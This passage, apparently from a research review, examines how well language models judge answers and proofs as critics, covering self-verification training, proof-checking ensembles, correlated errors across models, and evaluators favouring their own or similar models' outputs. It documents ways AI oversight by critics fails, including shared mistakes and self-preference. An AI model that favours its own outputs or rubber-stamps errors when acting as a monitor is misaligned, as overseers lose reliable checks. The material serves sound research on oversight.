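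Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers they had accepted, and repeated the cycle. On GSM8K the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. On harder competition problems it took four rounds. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts, apparently because they had converged on wrong answers that they kept accepting. This did not happen when the researchers filtered the answers with an answer key.

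A frozen generator doesn't go through these rounds, but its developer may have put it through similar ones before release. Song and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1's training already included such a step. A generator trained this way may gain less from its own verdicts.

### When a good solver is a poor judge

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks. The tasks included multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and they overlooked small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria made their judgments more accurate.

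That is consistent with the positive gaps on GSM8K, because a model can judge less accurately than it solves and still gain from filtering its own answers. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of equally hard questions, and as a critic accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy as a critic is 77.5%, well below its 90% accuracy as a solver. Yet by the precision formula, 0.855/(0.855 + 0.04) = 95.5% of the answers it accepts are right, so filtering gains 5.5 points. A positive gap is a much weaker requirement than judging better than solving or re-solving.

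When a question has a single answer that can be compared, a model can judge a proposed answer by solving the question again and checking whether the two match. If the model's verdicts are less accurate than its own solving, they are also less accurate than this method would be in its worst case, unless the wrong answers came mainly from the harder questions. The finding therefore counts against premise 2, but it doesn't show that critics are useless.

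Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and critics and found that, across all problems, the better solvers had higher balanced accuracy as critics. One reason seems to be that critics often re-solve the problem. In the formula, a re-solving critic accepts right answers at the rate s, so it should accept a smaller share of them as problems get harder. Zhou and colleagues observed that decline in every family of models, and in some of the written judgements the critic works out its own answer and compares it with the one given. The share of wrong answers that critics rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

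On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10 to 30% of attempts on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the most capable critics. A critic that solves 30% of the problems could reach 65% by solving each problem itself and comparing answers, provided it never made the same mistakes as the generator. Under the same condition, a critic that solves half of them could reach 75%, so either the best critics did not use their full ability or they often shared the generator's errors.

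On hard questions in language and science reasoning, balanced accuracy fell below 50%. A critic that judges by re-solving the question can also score below 50% when a multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option. If the critic's own answer is right 20% of the time and nine in ten of its wrong answers match the generator's, it accepts 20% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that recent models re-solve problems. The researchers built mathematics solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Some had their steps shuffled, some lacked an essential step, some used circular reasoning, and some relied on a fact that the researchers had deleted from the question. A critic that only compares final answers will pass all of them. The task was to grade each solution from 0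 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as spotting the flaw.

| | Solving the problems | Spotting flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% |

Claude Fable 5 was the best of nine models. All nine did well on ordinary solutions, giving full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound ones and marking down at least 97.4% of those with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. The 195 human participants, all US adults, worked on easier problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models', but their two scores differed by only about 6 points. People also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more reasoning when grading these flawed solutions than when solving the problems.

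Sun and colleagues then took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had wrongly accepted and added one to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models now rejected between 51% and 87% of the solutions, which shows that their verdicts had depended heavily on whether the final answer was right.

These failures come from a different task than the one in the other studies. By the usual definition of correctness, a critic that accepts a right answer with shuffled steps has given the right verdict. Graders can also disagree about whether a missing step is a flaw, and people did little better than chance on those solutions. The results matter for premise 2 because they show how models judge. If a critic reaches its verdict by solving the problem, judging is no easier for it than solving, and it has little basis for a verdict on problems it can't solve.

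### Training one ability without the other

If judging were a by-product of solving, training a model to solve problems would also improve its judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own answers were correct, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Both copies had 1,000 training steps.

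The researchers then had the models judge solutions written by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They also measured how well the trained copies solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | Judging: no extra training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
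|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training to solve barely changed the smallest model's judging and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't correspondingly improve judging. But the largest model's judging improved by 4.4 points after it was trained to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge. Three models from one family are too few to show whether the difference between the two kinds of training disappears with size.

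The re-solving baseline suggests that the small models trained to solve weren't fully using that ability when they judged. If the test had contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the critic's errors had never matched the other model's, the copies trained to solve could have reached judging accuracies of about 60%, 64% and 69% by re-solving the problems. The two smaller ones fell 14 and 9 points short. Under the same assumptions, the copies trained to judge could have reached 61%, 65% and 69%, and they did about that well. The comparison is rough because the actual judging figures are plain accuracies, which depend on the mix of right and wrong solutions. But it fits the idea that training to judge taught the models to use their existing ability to solve problems, rather than a separate skill of checking.

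Training to judge also improved solving. The last two columns of the table leave out the original models, so they show only that training to judge did about as well as training to solve. For the smallest model, using majority votes over 32 answers, training to judge raised the original's score from 52.2% to 55.2% on MATH-500 and from 22.4% to 25.8% on a set of olympiad problems, more than training to solve did. The copies trained to judge also wrote less than those trained to solve, with the 7-billion-parameter one using about a quarter as much text per problem.

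The smallest model's verdicts helped it choose among its own answers only after it was trained to judge. Adding those verdicts to the majority vote then raised its MATH-500 score from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the copy trained to solve problems, adding its own verdicts lowered the score from 54.2% to 53.0%.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Factual questions provide the best evidence for premise 2, even though it looked weakest on them in Song and colleagues' results. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked models for facts such as the final score of a particular basketball game, and also asked them to judge the true score and a false one. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected the false one 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy as a judge was therefore 84%, compared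 with at most 75% if it had judged by re-solving. The test included a true and a false score for each game, so differences in difficulty between games can't explain the result.

Partial knowledge probably helps a model judge answers. A model that has learned who won a game, but not the score, can reject any score that has the other team winning. How much this helps depends on how plausible the false answers are. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

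The choice of answers to judge also explains most of the apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on trivia. In their test, each model judged its own answers, so the wrong ones were those it found plausible. If it never produced the right answer, it had no right answer to pick. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer whether or not the model could recall it. Their result is encouraging for a critic that checks someone else's claims, but less relevant to a model checking its own. The models in the two studies are also about two years of development apart, and neither study separates the effect of newer models from that of the different test design.

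Davidson and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to see where the advantage comes from. Every model learned to judge statements of a fact before it could produce the fact. For part of the training, a model could recall almost none of the answers, so re-solving the question would have been no better than chance, yet its verdicts were well above chance. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while judging accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A critic may therefore be able to judge facts that it never learned well enough to state or can no longer state.

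When GPT 5.4 models reasoned for longer, they accepted more of the true statements but also more of the false ones, so their overall accuracy at judging hardly changed. Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones.

Direct verdicts did worst on facts that had changed. When Davidson and colleagues trained the open-weight models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models began producing the new answer but still accepted both as correct. The training data had never stated that the old answer was wrong. Commercial models showed a weaker form of the same problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position and week if it had held that position a week earlier or later. Re-solving would have worked better for the retrained models, because a critic that answered the question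 itself would have produced the new answer and rejected the old one.

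## Coherence and correctness: what a critic can see in a rationale

Premise 3 is that the generator's errors show in the text the critic reads. A critic can most directly check whether a rationale is coherent, meaning that its steps follow from one another and support the answer. The answer's correctness is a separate matter, which a critic without an answer key often has to infer from the rationale.

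### Four combinations

Coherence and correctness can combine in four ways, as these short responses to the loaf question show:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent rationale | "Tuesday's sales are 40 + 20 = 60, so the total is 40 + 60 = 100." | "Tuesday's sales are half of 40, or 20, so the total is 40 + 20 = 60." |
| Incoherent rationale | "Tuesday's sales are half of 40, or 20, so the total is 40 + 20 = 100." | "Tuesday's sales are 40 + 20 = 60, so the total is 40 + 60 = 110." |

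Real models also produce incoherent responses of both kinds. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on logic problems with unfamiliar names for the operators. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in which every written step was right but the stated answer was wrong. A critic can catch such an error by comparing the answer with the last step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an example of the opposite case, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right conclusion on a deduction problem but its steps did not support it, so it may have been right by luck.

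A critic that judges only coherence gets two of the four cases wrong. It accepts the coherent response that ended in 60, and it rejects the incoherent one that ended in 100, although 100 is correct by the usual definition.

### What a check of the steps misses

Such a critic can still be useful. Suppose that all the right answers in the earlier table of 100 responses had coherent rationales and that the critic judged coherence perfectly. It would accept the 60 right answers and the 15 misreadings, raising the share of right answers from 60% to 80% entirely by catching slips. If the generator always added correctly but sometimes misread the question, the critic would accept every response, and the share of right answers would not change.

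*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, 2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The training reduced errors in the steps of their rationales, but it did not always make the solutions correct. If this is typical, a larger share of a generator's wrong solutions will have coherent rationales after training.

A critic can catch the misreading only by comparing the steps with the question as well as with each other. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) separates these two checks. It translates each step into formal logic and identifies the step's premises, which may come from an earlier step, the source text or common knowledge. A program then checks whether the step follows from its premises, and a person or a model can judge whether the premises are justified. In the loaf example, the program would pass 40 + 20 =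 60. The error is in the premise that Tuesday's sales were half of Monday's, which the question does not support. But the person or model judging that premise would miss the error if they misread the question in the same way.

### Why proofs favour the critic

For the loaf question, only the final number has to be right. A proof is correct only if every step follows from what the problem gives, from earlier steps or from established results, and the steps together establish the claim. A broken argument for a true theorem is therefore a wrong answer, so a proof can't be both incoherent and right. A coherent proof can still be wrong if it starts from an assumption that the problem doesn't allow or proves a different claim. The critic can find both faults by comparing the proof with the problem.

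Judging a proof requires only the problem, the proof and established mathematics. When the problem states what to prove, the critic can't check the proof by solving the problem again and comparing final answers, so it has to examine the argument.

Some flaws in a rationale are omissions. For example, a proof about all integers that covers only the odd ones may contain no false statements, so the critic has to notice that the even case is missing.

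### How well critics judge proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as critics of proofs that language models had written for Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs, and in two of the three data sets only a score of 7 out of 7 counted as correct. The critics saw neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. Their balanced accuracy, averaged over three sets of instructions, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

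The small models did worse than the large commercial models mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the share of valid proofs they rejected differed by only 1.1 points. In the paper, an accepted flawed proof is a false negative. The small models also gave less consistent verdicts when they judged the same proof three times.

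Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, found the same tendency in verdicts on single steps. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 58% of them correct. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if it followed from that mistake. Under this rule, both steps of the loaf misreading would be wrong, so a critic has to track errors through the solution rather than judge each step only by the one before it.

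The rates below are calculated from the two summary scores that the researchers report for each critic.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

The weakest critics accepted nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the critics ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that judging may require some of that ability.

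They also compared the share of steps that each of the three generators got right with the share of its own steps that it judged accurately. The second share was almost always higher, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But if a model marked every step correct, the two shares would be equal, because its verdicts would be right only on the steps it got right. The result shows that these models judged their steps better than they would have by accepting all of them, which is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it appears.

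### Repeated errors and missing steps

Naik and colleagues read the critics' explanations for accepting flawed proofs and found two common failures. In the first, the critic repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, accepted a proof that combined inequalities invalidly. It caught the error when instructed to identify what each step depended on and check that the conclusion followed.

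In the second failure, the critic supplied justifications that the proof lacked, without saying so, and then judged the repaired version. Skill at solving can make a critic worse at judging in this way. The researchers found instructions that make use of this habit by having the critic try to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed specific changes.

Pandit and colleagues found similar problems with Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance. It accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. It also accepted a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out.

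Incomplete reasoning also stands out in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026). Ten models wrote answers with rationales of a specified kind, such as a right answer with flawed reasoning. Each model then judged whether its own result fitted the description. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the model had to write | Average agreement |
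|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

The judging question asked whether the response fitted the description, so "yes" counted as agreement. The score for incomplete reasoning means the models said yes only about 46% of the time, slightly below chance. They may have failed to notice what was missing, or they may have written a complete rationale despite their instructions. Nobody checked the rationales independently, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Scores also varied widely between models. On right answers with wrong reasoning, GPT-4o agreed with itself every time, while GPT-5 scored −0.05.

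This kind of agreement is not evidence of reliability. Mancoridis and Hitzig averaged each model's agreement over 12 tests, including these four, and compared it with how often the model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in simulated medical cases. Models with higher agreement repeated more mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for performance on medical exam questions. The comparison covers only ten models and can't show that agreement causes mistakes. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept.

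The link weakened substantially when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning. They suggest that a model that writes and then endorses an incomplete rationale is likely to omit safety warnings from medical advice. But this explanation doesn't fit the test's scoring, in which a model scored well by recognising that its own rationale was incomplete. A general tendency to answer yes would also raise the scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

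### Finding more of the errors

Critics miss some errors that they could find with different instructions. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, write and refine instructions for GPT-OSS-120B so that at least one set would expose the actual error in each flawed proof. Twelve sets together exposed 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest single set exposed 108. The agent refined the instructions on these same proofs, so they would probably expose a smaller share of the errors in new ones. Rejecting a proof whenever the critic finds fault under any of the twelve sets would be too strict, because it rejected more than a third of valid proofs under some single sets.

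The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination that would also accept valid proofs. The resulting ensemble calls the same model 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading instructions, and the other seven each have a special focus, such as whether every theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. The system accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

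On one data set, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the large commercial models. (The paper gives 9.1 points as its largest gain, but these figures differ by 9.7.) The share of proofs on which three repeated runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. On another data set, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of valid ones. Its t/f was therefore about 6, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that a proof was valid by about six.

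The variety of instructions accounts for much of the gain. Twelve calls with the same instructions did worse, and so did a single call with all the instructions merged. Pandit and colleagues also found that majority votes over as many as 16 quick readings barely improved the step verdicts of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of the same model. Letting the smaller model reason longer raised its balanced F1 score from 59.7 to 70.9.

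But stricter step-by-step checking can make a critic less accurate. Under one set of instructions that required it, GPT-5.2 rejected so many valid proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic focused on single steps can miss how the whole argument resolves an apparent inconsistency.

### Proposing errors and then confirming them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that produce many more proofs than experts can read, few of them valid. To avoid losing too many valid proofs, they limit the share of these that a critic may reject. The best critic is the one that rejects the largest share of flawed proofs within that limit.

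Their system, OSVerify, divides the critic's work between two roles. The first, the proposer, looks for possible errors. A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too simple to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole proof. The proposer reads each piece alongside the problem and the full proof, then lists specific claims or steps that may be wrong and explains why.

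The second role, the validator, judges each proposed error 16 times, each time calling it unreal, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error receives, and the system rejects the proof if this score reaches a cut-off. One confirmed error is therefore enough to reject a proof, and a false alarm doesn't lead to rejection unless the validator upholds it.

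The table shows the percentage of flawed proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the model used in every role. The problems came from the Putnam university competition, Hard2Verify, and First Proof, which is a set of research-level problems.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict on the whole proof | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
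| Vote over 16 such verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the plain judge rejected more than 5% of valid proofs, so it could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage, because when each method used about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per Putnam proof, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of flawed proofs and voting rejected 41.4%.

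The effect on experts' workload can be large. On average, an expert must read 1 divided by the precision accepted proofs to find a valid one. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is valid and the critic accepts 95% of valid proofs. At the Putnam rejection rates, the expert would read about 65 proofs per valid one with voting, 32 with OSVerify and 12 with the trained validator, compared with 100 without a critic.

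The test sets are small, though. Hard2Verify and First Proof have only 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows a critic to wrongly reject one in each. The researchers also chose the cut-offs on the same proofs they used for testing. In a separate check, they set the cut-off using 100 other valid Putnam proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed test proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Under the same procedure, voting could not reject any proof.

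Writing style may also explain part of the Putnam results. All the valid proofs in that set are official solutions and models wrote all the flawed ones, so a critic could raise its score by recognising how models write. Training the validator, partly on other Putnam solutions, added 19 points on that set but only 4 on First Proof and none on Hard2Verify, where models wrote every solution.

Nie and colleagues designed the system on the theory that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. As evidence, they report how often GPT-OSS-120B correctly gave a higher score to an item it should reject than to one it shouldn't. It did so 68% of the time for whole First Proof solutions and 90% of the time for proposed errors. The comparison isn't exact, because people labelled the solutions and another model labelled the proposed errors.

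As in *Pessimistic Verification*, some of the human labels were wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled valid were flawed, even though the labelling had included three rounds of review. One solution relied on a false claim about dividing a rectangle into smaller ones, which a simple drawing with three rectangles disproves.

With stronger models in both roles, OSVerify has found errors in research papers that other AI reviews missed. It found mistakes in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error, but OSVerify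 found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These examples show that strong models can repeatedly miss an error that is visible in the text. They don't show how often OSVerify misses errors, because Liu helped develop it and chose the examples.

### Whether the text shows what decided the answer

A rationale can also misrepresent how the generator reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a rationale valid if its reasoning is sound, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Validity is enough for a critic that only has to accept or reject a proof, but one meant to show the generator where it went wrong would also benefit from knowing which steps decided the outcome.

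In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics can identify those steps. They took mathematics responses from small Qwen3 models and restarted the generator 50 times from each point in a response. The share of restarts that reached the original final answer shows how settled the answer was at that point. They counted a step as consequential if it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points. In one response, the generator wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first had no effect, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

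Only about 2% of steps were consequential, and untrained judges were poor at finding them. Critics trained for the task did better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55 to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In responses with right answers, the figure was 8 to 16%. The critics may have done well on wrong answers partly by using an easy pattern, since the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer.

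This matters for critics that score each step by its effect on the final answer. Pandit and colleagues say that process reward models, the usual name for critics that score solutions step by step, measure only whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct. Critics did even worse than in the main test when Du and colleagues asked them to predict how much each step changed the chance of a correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best open process reward models, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in an older set of solutions but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

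Sometimes no step in the rationale decides the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the question included a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained one. In most cases the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began. A critic could read the hint and assess the arguments that followed, but could not tell from those arguments how much the hint had influenced the answer.

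## How the match between critic and generator matters

Premise 4 is that the critic does not make the generator's mistakes. Suppose three critics judge answers to the loaf question by solving it again, and each gets the right total of 100 in 60% of attempts, as often as the generator does. The first always gets the same answer as the generator, so it accepts everything, and 60% of the accepted answers are right, the same as with no critic. The second makes the generator's mistakes at the same rates but independently, and 81% of the answers it accepts are right, as in the earlier voting example. The third's only mistake is reading "half as many again" as "twice as many", which gives 120. The generator never answers 120, so every answer this critic accepts is right.

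All three are equally good at the problem. An acceptance from the first is worthless because the two models never fail differently.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%. The random baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a critic that shares the generator's mistake accepts it whatever the reason.

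This agreement rate is q in the earlier formula for a critic that re-solves the question. Suppose both models solve a question 60% of the time. If q is 1/3, the critic accepts 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, so 87% of accepted answers are right. If q is 0.6, it accepts 24% of wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 79%.

Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

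Choosing a critic from another developer reduces the overlap in errors only somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' four-option data, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while accuracy one standard deviation above average raised it by about 5. In the larger data set, the increases were 7 points for sharing a developer and 1 point for accuracy. Developers' names can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

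### Critics from the same family

Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, from sudoku to social science. Verifier gain (the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy) was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger within families, and largest across families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from judging their own answers. They accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

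Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, had a similar effect. It improved solving by 8.2% on average for the Qwen2.5 models and by 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging their own answers, but they became better at judging other families' answers.

These comparisons change the generator as well as the critic. When a strong model judges other families, the generators are weaker on average than the model itself and leave more errors to remove. A critic that accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy by 26 points when the generator is right half the time, but by only 7 points when it is right 90% of the time. A strong model's judgments could therefore improve its own answers less than those of other models, even if it showed no bias towards its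 own mistakes.

The room for improvement doesn't limit the false acceptance rate in this way, but the generator's strength still affects it, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. Some of the rise in false acceptance that Lu and colleagues observed may therefore come from the generator's strength rather than its relation to the critic. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to two equally able critics, one related to the generator and one not.

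Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists from different models. Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the critic assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result across families, but within families gain rose very slightly with similarity. Neither measure distinguishes similarity due to shared mistakes from similarity due to shared correct answers. Two accurate models will often write similar solutions, and a critic can add less when the generator is already accurate.

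The family labels are also imperfect. The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its own R1 model. In some cross-family pairs, both models therefore derive from Qwen, which probably makes the advantage of an unrelated critic look smaller than it is.

### Do newer models already check themselves?

Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained a little. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models gain less because they already check their work while solving. They found at least one phrase such as "let me check", "hold on" or "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families.

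This is weak evidence for the explanation. The search counts phrases rather than actual checks, and its list includes common words such as "mistake". A solution counts if it contains a single match, so longer solutions are more likely to count. The search also doesn't show whether a check changed the answer. The comparison covers only four families, and the two that use these phrases most are also the most accurate, so they have less to gain from any critic. A better test would stop one model from checking while it solves and measure whether it then gains more from a separate check.

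Earlier checking also can't be the whole explanation, because a second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. The weaker critic in the precision example raised accuracy from 60% to 77%, and a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise it to 88%. The second check adds nothing only if it repeats the first one's mistakes. So Lu and colleagues' explanation also depends on shared errors, here between two checks by the same model. This would fit Song and colleagues' finding that the generation-verification gap nearly vanished when models trained on answers they had accepted.

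### Do models favour their own answers?

A critic might also accept a wrong answer because it recognises the answer as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested for self-preference using summaries of news articles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to prefer their own summaries to those by people or other models. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels that identified each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

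The experiment could not show how much of the preference was mistaken, because summaries have no answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers. On MATH-500, the study looked at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one.

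That 86% doesn't show favouritism either, since the questions a model gets wrong are also the ones it is least able to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then having the judge compare it with the same alternative. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers an average 48.1% probability of being the better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers a probability 1.5 points higher.

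Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared with other models' answers. When GPT-5 had judged a summary inferior, GPT-4 was less likely to pick it if GPT-4 had written it than if another model had. Larger Qwen2.5 models still showed a real preference for their own work. Qwen2.5-72B's preference was 20 points on MATH-500, though that estimate comes from only 20 questions.

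Hiding who wrote an answer won't fix most of the problem. A different model is a useful critic only if it can judge the questions that the generator gets wrong. Having the critic reason before judging may not be enough. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the preference for wrong answers, but in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled comparison the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference.

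### Favouring similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether a critic also favours other models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often just by being right:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is how often they would do so if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. (The researchers use the models' probabilities for each option, not just their final choices.)

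Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but after controlling for it, the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

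A critic that solves the problem itself and accepts whatever matches its own answer will accept more answers from a model that makes the same mistakes. This could produce the pattern without any preference for a familiar style. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

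They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same. Some of the "mistakes" that strong models share may be correct answers marked wrong by faulty answer keys, and these make up a larger share of a model's errors as it improves. But if most of the trend is real, finding a strong critic with different weaknesses will get harder.

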